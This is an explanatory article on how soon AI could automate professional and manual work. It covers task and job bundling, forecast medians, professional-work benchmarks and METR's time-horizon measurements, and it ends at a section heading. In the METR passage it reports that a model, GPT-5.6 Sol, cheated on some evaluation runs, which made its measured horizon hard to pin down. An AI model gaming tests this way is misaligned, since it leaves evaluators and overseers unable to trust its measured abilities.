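# How soon AI could automate manual and professional work, and why the forecasts keep changing

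## What counts as automating a job, and what do the forecasts measure?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. It is much older than computers. Power looms took over weaving and tractors took over ploughing, and accounting software later took over most of the arithmetic in bookkeeping. Artificial intelligence (AI) widens the range of work that machines might take over, because AI systems can now write software, draft contracts and spot possible tumours on scans, and several companies are building robots around the same technology. Economists, AI researchers and company heads differ by decades on how soon machines could do most professional and manual work. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about the technology, and a good deal of it comes from people using "automate" for different events.

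### Tasks and jobs

A task is one piece of work with a result, such as reading a scan. A job is a set of tasks that one person is responsible for. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* gives the example of radiologists, who not only detect abnormalities but also check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, tell people about them and sign the report.

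An example from bookkeeping makes the arithmetic easier to follow. *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in the US Labor Department's occupation database O*NET OnLine, lists thirty tasks. The table below assigns ten of them to an imaginary bookkeeper at a small building firm, with made-up hours.

| Task | Hours a week before | Hours a week after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record transactions in the ledger | 8 | 0 |
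| Match order forms with invoices | 5 | 0 |
| Code documents by company procedure | 4 | 0 |
| Reconcile bank transactions | 4 | 0 |
| Process payroll | 4 | 0 |
| Issue bills and statements | 3 | 0 |
| Calculate interest and amounts due | 2 | 0 |
| Trace and report discrepancies | 5 | 7 |
| Complete and submit tax forms | 3 | 3 |
| Receive and bank cash and cheques | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 12 |

Software now does seven of the ten tasks and has replaced 30 of the 40 hours, but the firm still needs a bookkeeper. When an invoice shows 60 sheets of plasterboard and the foreman remembers 40 arriving, someone has to ring up and sort it out. This task takes two hours more than before because the bookkeeper now also looks into entries the software flags as doubtful. Software can fill in the tax form, but the owner wants a person to take responsibility for it. A better AI system might ring the foreman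 itself, which would leave the bookkeeper with fewer tasks.

The bookkeeper's position still exists, but it is now a 12-hour job. Ten such firms used to employ ten full-time bookkeepers and now have enough work for three. Whether the other seven lose their jobs depends on demand. To keep all ten busy, customers would have to buy more than three times as much bookkeeping at its new, lower price. So "how much of bookkeeping has AI automated?" has several correct answers here: 70% of the tasks, 75% of the original hours, between none and 70% of the positions, and none of the occupation.

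Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimate that the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in the US fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. They argue that computers automated the clerks' easier tasks and left problem-solving, which fewer people are qualified to do. For inventory clerks, computers automated the harder tasks and left counting and stocking. More people could then do the job, so employment rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason, which is that productivity rose until customers had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

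*Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, projects that the number of these jobs will fall by only 6%, from 1,532,400 in 2025 to 1,446,800 in 2035. These counts are on a different basis from the census figures above. The bureau is forecasting employment, so its projection could be right even if software is able to do nearly every bookkeeping task by 2035.

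Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that counting the tasks AI can do is an incomplete guide to its effect on jobs, because "labor markets price jobs, not tasks". If a job's tasks are easy to separate (a weak bundle), an employer can give one of them to AI and keep a narrower human job. If the tasks depend heavily on one another, the job stays whole and AI assists the person doing it. These bundles can also change. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) summarises recent theory that treats a job's boundaries as a compromise between the gains from specialising and the cost of coordinating, both of which AI can change.

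Bundling doesn't protect everyone, though. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that it can preserve the top job while eliminating a less expert role that used to include the automated task. Large companies employ accounts payable clerks with much narrower duties than the builder's bookkeeper. If a clerk only matches orders with invoices, which is one row of the table, the same software automates the whole job.

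### Which tasks a machine can take

For a long time, economists' usual answer came from Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They called a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Driving through city traffic is an everyday chore, but they classed it as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules for it. They took the reason from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces and ride bicycles without being able to state how, so programmers have no explicit steps to encode. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox.

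Autor and colleagues classed record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly as routine work, where they expected computers to replace people. They classed medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing others as nonroutine, and expected computers to make those workers more productive. They expected computers to make little difference to cleaning and truck driving, which were nonroutine but manual. US data from 1960 to 1998 broadly fitted these predictions. On a scale where the average job of 1960 scores 50, routine cognitive work had fallen to 44 by 1998, and nonroutine work with people, such as managing, had risen to 62.

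The rule depended on programmers having to supply the steps, and machine learning removed that requirement. Another of their nonroutine examples was reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque. To automate this, engineers collect many thousands of photographed cheques along with the correct amounts. A program full of adjustable numbers estimates an amount, and a training procedure measures the error and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. This repeats until the estimates are good, including on cheques the program has never processed. Nobody writes a rule for telling a sloppy 7 from a 1. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, describe this as circumventing Polanyi's paradox, because the system infers the link between inputs and outputs by itself. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, make a similar claim,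 writing that modern AI has "arguably overcome" the paradox.

This weakens the old boundary, but other limits remain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a task suits machine learning when people can record its inputs and outputs well enough for a machine to learn the connection. It now matters less whether anyone can state the rule, and more whether there are enough examples and some way to tell a good result from a bad one. Reading a cheque meets these conditions better than calming an angry client does. Employers usually can't get the rule from the trained system either, so they have to judge the system by its results. Autor calls this problem Polanyi's revenge.

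Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had people rate how suitable for machine learning the work activities behind 18,156 tasks in 964 occupations were. Most occupations had some suitable tasks, but few if any had only suitable ones. The ratings describe the machine learning of 2018, before today's language models, so the share of unsuitable tasks is probably smaller now.

### Three dates for every task

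The date when a task is automated can mean three things. The first is the date of technical feasibility, when a machine can do the task. The second, usually later, is when the machine becomes cheaper than a person, counting installation, upkeep and the cost of mistakes. The third, later still, is when most employers have adopted it. Forecasters and journalists often switch between these dates, which can be far apart.

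A task can be technically feasible to automate but too expensive to be worth automating. Going Concern's *AI Probably Won’t Be Taking Over All the Inventory Counts* quotes an example from work on computer vision, software that interprets images. A small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 each, and checking food quality makes up about 6% of their duties. A camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and run, so the bakers keep doing it. Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI* reports that 80% of computer vision tasks were technically feasible to automate, but only 23% of tasks, weighted by pay, were also worth automating.

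Those percentages shouldn't be applied to office work in 2026, because the costs came largely from fitting a system to each business. A thousand such bakeries sharing one system would save $14 million a year between them, and a general-purpose model that many firms rent spreads its cost in the same way. Economists model the cost date as the point when a task switches from workers to machines. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), this happens as AI improves or the price of machines falls. Cheaper AI can therefore bring the cost date forward even if what AI can do stays the same.

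Adoption takes longer because firms have to reorganise around the technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the lag for technologies this general at years or even decades. In bookkeeping, for example, software has long been able to post transactions, but in August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics still expected the move away from manual data entry to take place over the coming decade.

Widely quoted figures on "exposure" to AI are relevant only to the earliest date at which work could be automated. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas discusses a finding that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of around 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. Tasks that AI only helps workers do also count as affected. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond AI Exposure* that such measures cannot predict the pace of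 automation because they measure overall potential.

### What a forecast consists of

A usable forecast needs an event defined clearly enough that people could later agree whether it happened. Changing the definition can move the forecast date by decades. In surveys, AI researchers have expected machines to be able to do every task long before every occupation is automated, although the two sound nearly the same. The "Automated Coder" in the AI 2027 project, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, covers only programming at a leading AI company.

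The forecaster then spreads probability over dates. Suppose that in December 2026 someone considers the event "an AI system can do every task in a bookkeeper's job as well as a person, for less money", and answers like this:

| By the end of | Chance that it has happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2035 | 50% |
| 2060 | 75% |
| Ever | 75% |

The median is 2035, meaning the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. The missing 25% is the chance that it never happens. The seven years from 2029 to 2035 share 40 percentage points, so if these are spread evenly, 2035 itself gets less than 6%. People often misread "median 2035" as "it will happen around 2035". The forecast has no average date, because it includes a 25% chance that the event never happens.

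Adding a condition also changes the median. If the question is when the event will happen, assuming it ever does, the 25% chance that it never happens is excluded. The median then becomes the date by which the original forecast gives a 37.5% probability, which is late 2033. Other common conditions are that no major war intervenes or that governments don't halt development. Two people who agree completely can appear to disagree if one gives a conditional median and the other an unconditional one.

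Medians also move when nobody has learned anything surprising. If 2028 ends without the event, the forecaster removes the 10% and rescales the rest. Half of the remaining 90 points is 45, so the new median is the date by which the original table gave 55%. If the later probability is spread evenly from 2036 to 2060, that date is the end of 2040. The median has moved back five years even though the forecaster has only followed the original table. If the event had happened in 2028, that wouldn't have refuted the forecast either, because things given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts.

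A group's median forecast is usually the middle person's answer, and it can hide a split. If half the members of a panel give dates near 2030 and half give dates near 2080, the median may be a date that none of them believes.

Forecasts of automation come from five kinds of source:

- Trend extrapolators take a measured series, such as test scores over time, and extend the line.
- Modellers write down assumptions about computing power, research effort and so on, and calculate the dates that follow.
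- Survey researchers ask many experts the same question and report the spread of answers.
- Tournament organisers collect probabilities on questions that will resolve, then score the forecasters against what happened.
- Company executives make public statements, often with inside knowledge and usually with a commercial interest.

The executives' statements tend to leave out the most. Chicago Booth Review reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He gives an event and a deadline but no probability, and "could" is compatible with a 5% chance or a 60% one.

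### Sceptical and alarmed

"Sceptical" here means expecting slow change, and "alarmed" means expecting change that is both fast and dangerous. But speed and danger are separate matters. Elon Musk has talked of a sweeping but benign change after which "probably none of us will have a job". Someone else might expect the technology to take forty years and still think it will end badly.

Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will work for a living in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050. They don't dismiss the possibility that machines will one day exceed all human capacities. If that happens, they worry about how a democracy would stay stable once most adults can no longer earn a significant income from their work.

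## How much professional work can AI already do to a professional standard?

On one well-known test of desk work, the best AI model in April 2026 did at least as well as a professional on 85% of tasks. On another, the best model in July did so on 16% of projects. Both figures come from careful measurements, but the tests cover different work and define a pass differently.

Tests like these, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, are called benchmarks. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three that cover paid desk work other than programming. The table combines the paper's description of their designs with later scores.

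| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made by | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
| Work | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
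| Who judges | Experts, comparing with a professional's work | Trained evaluators, comparing with a professional's work | An AI model with a checklist |
| Top score | 84.9% (April 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |

### Single pieces of office work: GDPval

*Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced GDPval, a test of economically valuable work. OpenAI chose well-paid occupations that people do mainly on computers from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals then wrote thirty tasks for each occupation.

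In one task, the model plays the role of an account manager at a company that makes medical equipment. It gets a prospective client's request for a quote and a spreadsheet of prices. It has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online, work out a quote that meets them and return an Excel file. A human expert has done the same task. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, another expert in the field then reads the task and ranks the two files without knowing which is which. The result counts as a win, a tie or a loss for the model.

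The usual headline figure is the share of wins and ties. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. GPT-5, released about fifteen months later, did two to three times as well, depending on the metric, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 71%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly less than GPT-5.5, so differences of two or three points probably mean little.

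Because ties count toward a model's score, a model that equals the professionals would score above 50%. If two equally good people did all the tasks and the judges called 21% of them ties, as they did for GPT-5.2, each person would win half of the remaining 79% and score about 60%. GPT-5.2 won 50% and lost 29%, for a score of about 71%. On this test, then, models overtook the professionals around the end of 2025, and by April 2026 the judges preferred the professional's file only 15% of the time.

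Two things may have inflated the scores slightly, though neither comes close to explaining a rise from 14% to 85%. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed, such as a request for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that can look up what happened has an easier job than the expert had. Appearance may also affect the scores. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 overall, although OpenAI thought that GPT-5 was more accurate and that Claude's strength was layout and formatting.

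OpenAI seems to have stopped using GDPval. Its launch tables for GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September don't include it.

The July table does include GDPval-AA, a separate ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It uses only the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. An AI model (Gemini 3 Pro, as of February 2026) judges the work by comparing models' files with each other, never with a person's. The results are Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings of 1,760 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. If the ratings follow the usual scale, Fable 5 would beat GPT-5.5 about 82% of the time. So models kept getting better at this kind of work after April, but nobody can convert these ratings into a share of tasks done as well as a professional would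 do them. In April, GDPval-AA was one of ten tests in the company's main index. By October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed it among additional tests outside the index.

### Whole freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected work that people had already done for a living. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding a few dozen projects from elsewhere and filtering heavily, they kept 240. Each consists of the brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished work. Together the projects took more than 6,000 hours and were worth $143,991. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

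Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and judge whether the AI has met the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems, because almost every project fails, and evaluators who failed them all without opening the files would agree 100% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI systems hand in more complex work.

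*Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tested agents, meaning AI models that can use software and work through many steps without help. The best of the first batch, in October 2025, was Manus, a commercial agent that passed 2.5% of the projects and would have earned $1,720. The table shows some later results from Scale Labs' *RLI* leaderboard, with the number of projects each pass rate represents.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
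| --- | --- | --- |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Many reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's pass rate as 16.1%. *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, published by The Decoder, says that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before testing was finished. That rate corresponds to 35 passes out of 218, and the later figure of 15.8% fits 38 out of 240, so the most likely explanation is that evaluators later marked the other 22 projects and passed three of them. The change is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, 38 passes would be consistent with a true rate from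 about 11% to 21%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July.

Some of the sixfold rise comes from giving agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and very little of the software they needed. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the 2026 models get up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and that a second agent criticises each draft as a demanding client would. But Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents, and it passed only nine projects. Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, though only their budgets differed. Most of the recent gain therefore seems to have come from the models.

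Agents could spend up to $50 on a project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Most projects finished below the cap, but $150 is three-quarters of the median fee of $200, and the client would also pay for failed attempts. In 2025 OpenAI estimated a saving of about a hundredfold on GDPval tasks, counting only the model's running time and fees.

The failures in the first round were often crude. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and files that contradicted each other in 14.8%, and one submission could have several of these faults. For example, agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house that changed appearance from one view to the next. The projects that passed included sound effects for a retro video game, a vocal track separated from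 its accompaniment, logos, advertisements, written reports and code for interactive charts. Scale AI concluded that agents were good at making something new from a simple request but bad at editing existing work or following a detailed brief.

The automation rate misses a good deal of the improvement in AI's work, because attempts that fall short of a professional standard count as zero. In one jewellery project, the client has an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wants to see it with a marquise cut, which is a pointed oval. The brief includes a photograph and a table of specifications, and the designer has to deliver a 3D model of the new ring and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold. In 2025 an agent working on what appears to be the same project ignored the client's file and sent two AI-generated pictures of rings, which didn't match the original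 or each other. In 2026 Fable 5 built a 3D model and produced a much better ring, but it made the prongs that hold the stone as simple rounded shapes. The Center for AI Safety still judged the work unprofessional, so it counts as zero, as the 2025 attempt does.

Marking all this by hand is slow and expensive, so the Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.33%, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that was supposed to be behind it was crude and misshapen. An AI judge can miss such flaws because finding them requires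 opening the 3D file, and AI systems are still weak at operating that kind of software. This is another reason to treat GDPval-AA, which also depends on an AI judge, only as a ranking.

### Finding the right papers: APEX-Agents

The company Mercor built the APEX-Agents test around three highly paid jobs: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. People from these professions wrote the tasks. Unlike the other two tests, this one gives the agent far more material than it needs, including duplicate files and unrelated, half-finished projects.

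In one of the legal tasks, the agent has to decide whether information exposed in a data breach is personal data under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Its folder contains details of the breach and articles about the GDPR, but also papers about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside the EU. The agent has to work out which documents matter, apply the right law to the facts and write an answer. Another AI model then checks the answer against a list of facts it should include. Brand and Burnham consider an AI judge reasonable here because looking for stated facts is much easier than assessing a floor plan.

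In February 2026 the top score was 30%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The best score today is probably well above that, because models have since improved a lot on similar tests. (Artificial Analysis scores its own version, APEX-Agents-AA, separately.) The task writers used language models to make the tasks harder, and it's unclear how typical the resulting tasks are of real work, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that AI could do 30% of a banker's or lawyer's work. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the software held the agents back. Each agent had to manage 79 special-purpose tools, many of which only repackaged ordinary programming tools that the models could already use.

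### Why the scores are so far apart

In February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Task length doesn't explain these differences very well. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take a professional four times as long as GDPval tasks, but APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, and models did far worse on them than on GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, agents were at least as likely to pass long projects as short ones. For this reason the Center for AI Safety doesn't report time horizons, which measure an AI system by the length of task it can finish. Its examples of quick jobs that current models can't do are transcribing music and trying out a video game as it runs. Yet models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

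File types explain more of the gap. A GDPval task usually ends in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which a model can produce by writing text and code. A freelance project often ends in a 3D model, an animation or a piece of music. To make these well, an agent has to operate graphical software, then look at or listen to the result and notice what is wrong. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that couldn't check their work this way.

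The choice of projects made this difference larger. Mazeika and colleagues included only work that evaluators could inspect in a web viewer. This excluded work such as back-end programming, which handles the parts of a website that users never see, and models are unusually good at programming. They also left out tutoring and project management because these involve dealing with people. The automation rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all remote work that AI can do, and it could be too high or too low.

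Completing a whole project is also harder than producing one deliverable, because every part has to be right. An architecture project in the Remote Labor Index calls for a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the bathroom, all of which have to show the same flat. If an agent got each part of a project right 85% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would complete a five-part project 44% of the time and a ten-part project 20% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and real mistakes tend to cluster, but an agent can get most parts right and still fail most projects.

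The last difference is the standard. A GDPval judge only compares two files, so a model can win with work that a client would send back if the expert's version is worse. On the Remote Labor Index, the work has to match the freelancer's and also be acceptable to a client. Freelancers may also have chosen to sell old projects they were proud of, which would make their work harder to match. Nobody can yet say how much of the gap comes from the standard and how much from the work, so scoring the same deliverables under both rules would help a great deal.

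### What high scores would mean for whole professions

Brand and Burnham argued in February 2026 that even very high scores on all three tests would not mean that AI could automate the professions involved. In each test, the agent works alone from instructions that never change. It can't ask anyone a question, as the imaginary bookkeeper did by phoning the foreman about the missing plasterboard. It also doesn't need to know a company's policies or what the boss decided last month. Two of the tests provide exactly the information the task requires, while APEX-Agents makes the agent search for it.

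They expected AI systems with high scores to change professional work the way coding agents had already changed programming. People would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking the results.

Mazeika and colleagues are more willing to generalise. They point out that a calculator could replace people who did sums but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. An AI system that could do all current remote work, without having been trained narrowly for the test, would probably have general abilities like a person's, they argue, and could learn new jobs as they appeared. They still accept that an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people at the kinds of work left out of the test.

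The tests also cover much less of the economy than their names suggest. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations. Only 208 of the 923 occupations have a task covered by at least five test questions. Coverage is good for computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) and poor for healthcare practitioners (12 of 89).

Since February, the top GDPval score has risen from 74% to 84.9%, and the top automation rate from about 4% to 15.8%. Neither gain counts against Brand and Burnham's argument, because they expected scores to rise. They question how much a high score shows, and testing that requires work that is less neatly defined.

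In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves, and staff judged their work by the standards they apply to each other's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. Earlier, in February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho had tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, which failed every one.

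This result fits the original argument fairly well, because somebody still has to find and fix the problems in a research report that meets two-thirds of the criteria before it is usable. The result also suggests that messy, context-heavy work is a weaker barrier than it seemed at the start of the year. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one small organisation whose staff know a lot about AI. The percentage of marking criteria met also can't be compared directly with a GDPval score.

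Researchers keep introducing harder tests as scores on older ones approach the maximum. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test covering fields such as chip design, finance and law, on which the best model scores 12%. The researchers designed it to be difficult for current models, so the low score doesn't measure how much of a lawyer's job is safe from automation, just as the 84.9% score doesn't measure how much has already been automated. Low scores can also go out of date quickly. On AutomationBench, one of the professional-work tests that OpenAI now reports, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September.

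## How fast is the length of task that AI can finish growing?

A fixed test stops being useful once models pass nearly all of it. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tries to avoid this problem by measuring the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. For software tasks that a program can mark, that length grew from about two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in the autumn of 2026. Many forecasts build on this trend, including the AI 2027 project's models. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts and forecasters, asks its members to predict how the trend will continue.

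### How METR measures a time horizon

METR calls this length a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most of 2026 METR used 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anything from a second to more than 20 hours. The measurement has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.
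2. An AI agent attempts each task several times with the same instructions, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff then check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two.
4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and also the length at which it crosses 80%.

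In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula for the curve, which simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the h and β that best match each model's passes and fails. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Rearranging it gives the horizon for any reliability p:

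horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, as is often assumed. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. The long tasks METR has in mind are like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

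### The record since 2019

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
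| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the original set of 170 tasks in January 2026. They predate a March 2026 correction that fixed a fitting mistake and lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR found in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January update found a similar doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, because the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the older set.

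The speed surprised people who follow the measurements closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a longest horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year as a median, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

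METR no longer has enough long tasks to test the newest models. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and METR (2026) reported that the results fitted a roughly on-trend advance but couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested the same month, cheated on some runs. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts its horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

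In November, METR published results from a new set of tests with much longer tasks. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. Stronger models already exist. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but did not give a task length for it.

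The date when the horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours, depends on the doubling time and the starting point. A working month is 10.4 times Mythos Preview's 16 hours, so reaching it takes 3.4 doublings. That would take about 14 months (until the summer of 2027) if the horizon doubles every four months, or about 24 months (until the spring of 2028) if it doubles every seven. If the horizon is instead a 40-hour week in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a working month around the end of April 2027.

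### What the curve implies for reliability

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate in work such as bookkeeping. METR estimated Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, the length of task it can finish 80% of the time, at 3 hours 6 minutes. That is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and these two figures are enough to calculate its horizon at any other success rate.

For 80% reliability, (1/p − 1) is 1/4, so (1/4)^(1/β) must equal 186 minutes divided by 960 minutes, or 0.194. This makes 1/β about 1.18. For 95% reliability, (1/p − 1) is 1/19, which gives a task length of 960 × (1/19)^1.18, or about 29 minutes.

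| Reliability | Horizon implied for Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 95% | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

If all these horizons double at the same rate, as METR expects, the 95% horizon must double four times to grow from half an hour to a working day. That would take 16 months at the faster rate and 28 at the slower one. So AI may not be able to do a day's work dependably until more than a year after it can usually do it.

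The last two rows stretch the curve well beyond what the data support. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Models also sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, which this kind of curve doesn't capture well. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so its curve may be shallower than the one above. If that horizon were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the 95% horizon would drop to 19 minutes.

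The 95% figure in particular has a further problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A model that passes 95% of the two-minute tasks should therefore pass nearly 95% of the 30-minute tasks, so a tiny change in its success rate could move its 95% horizon anywhere between two and 30 minutes.

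### How much error there is in the numbers

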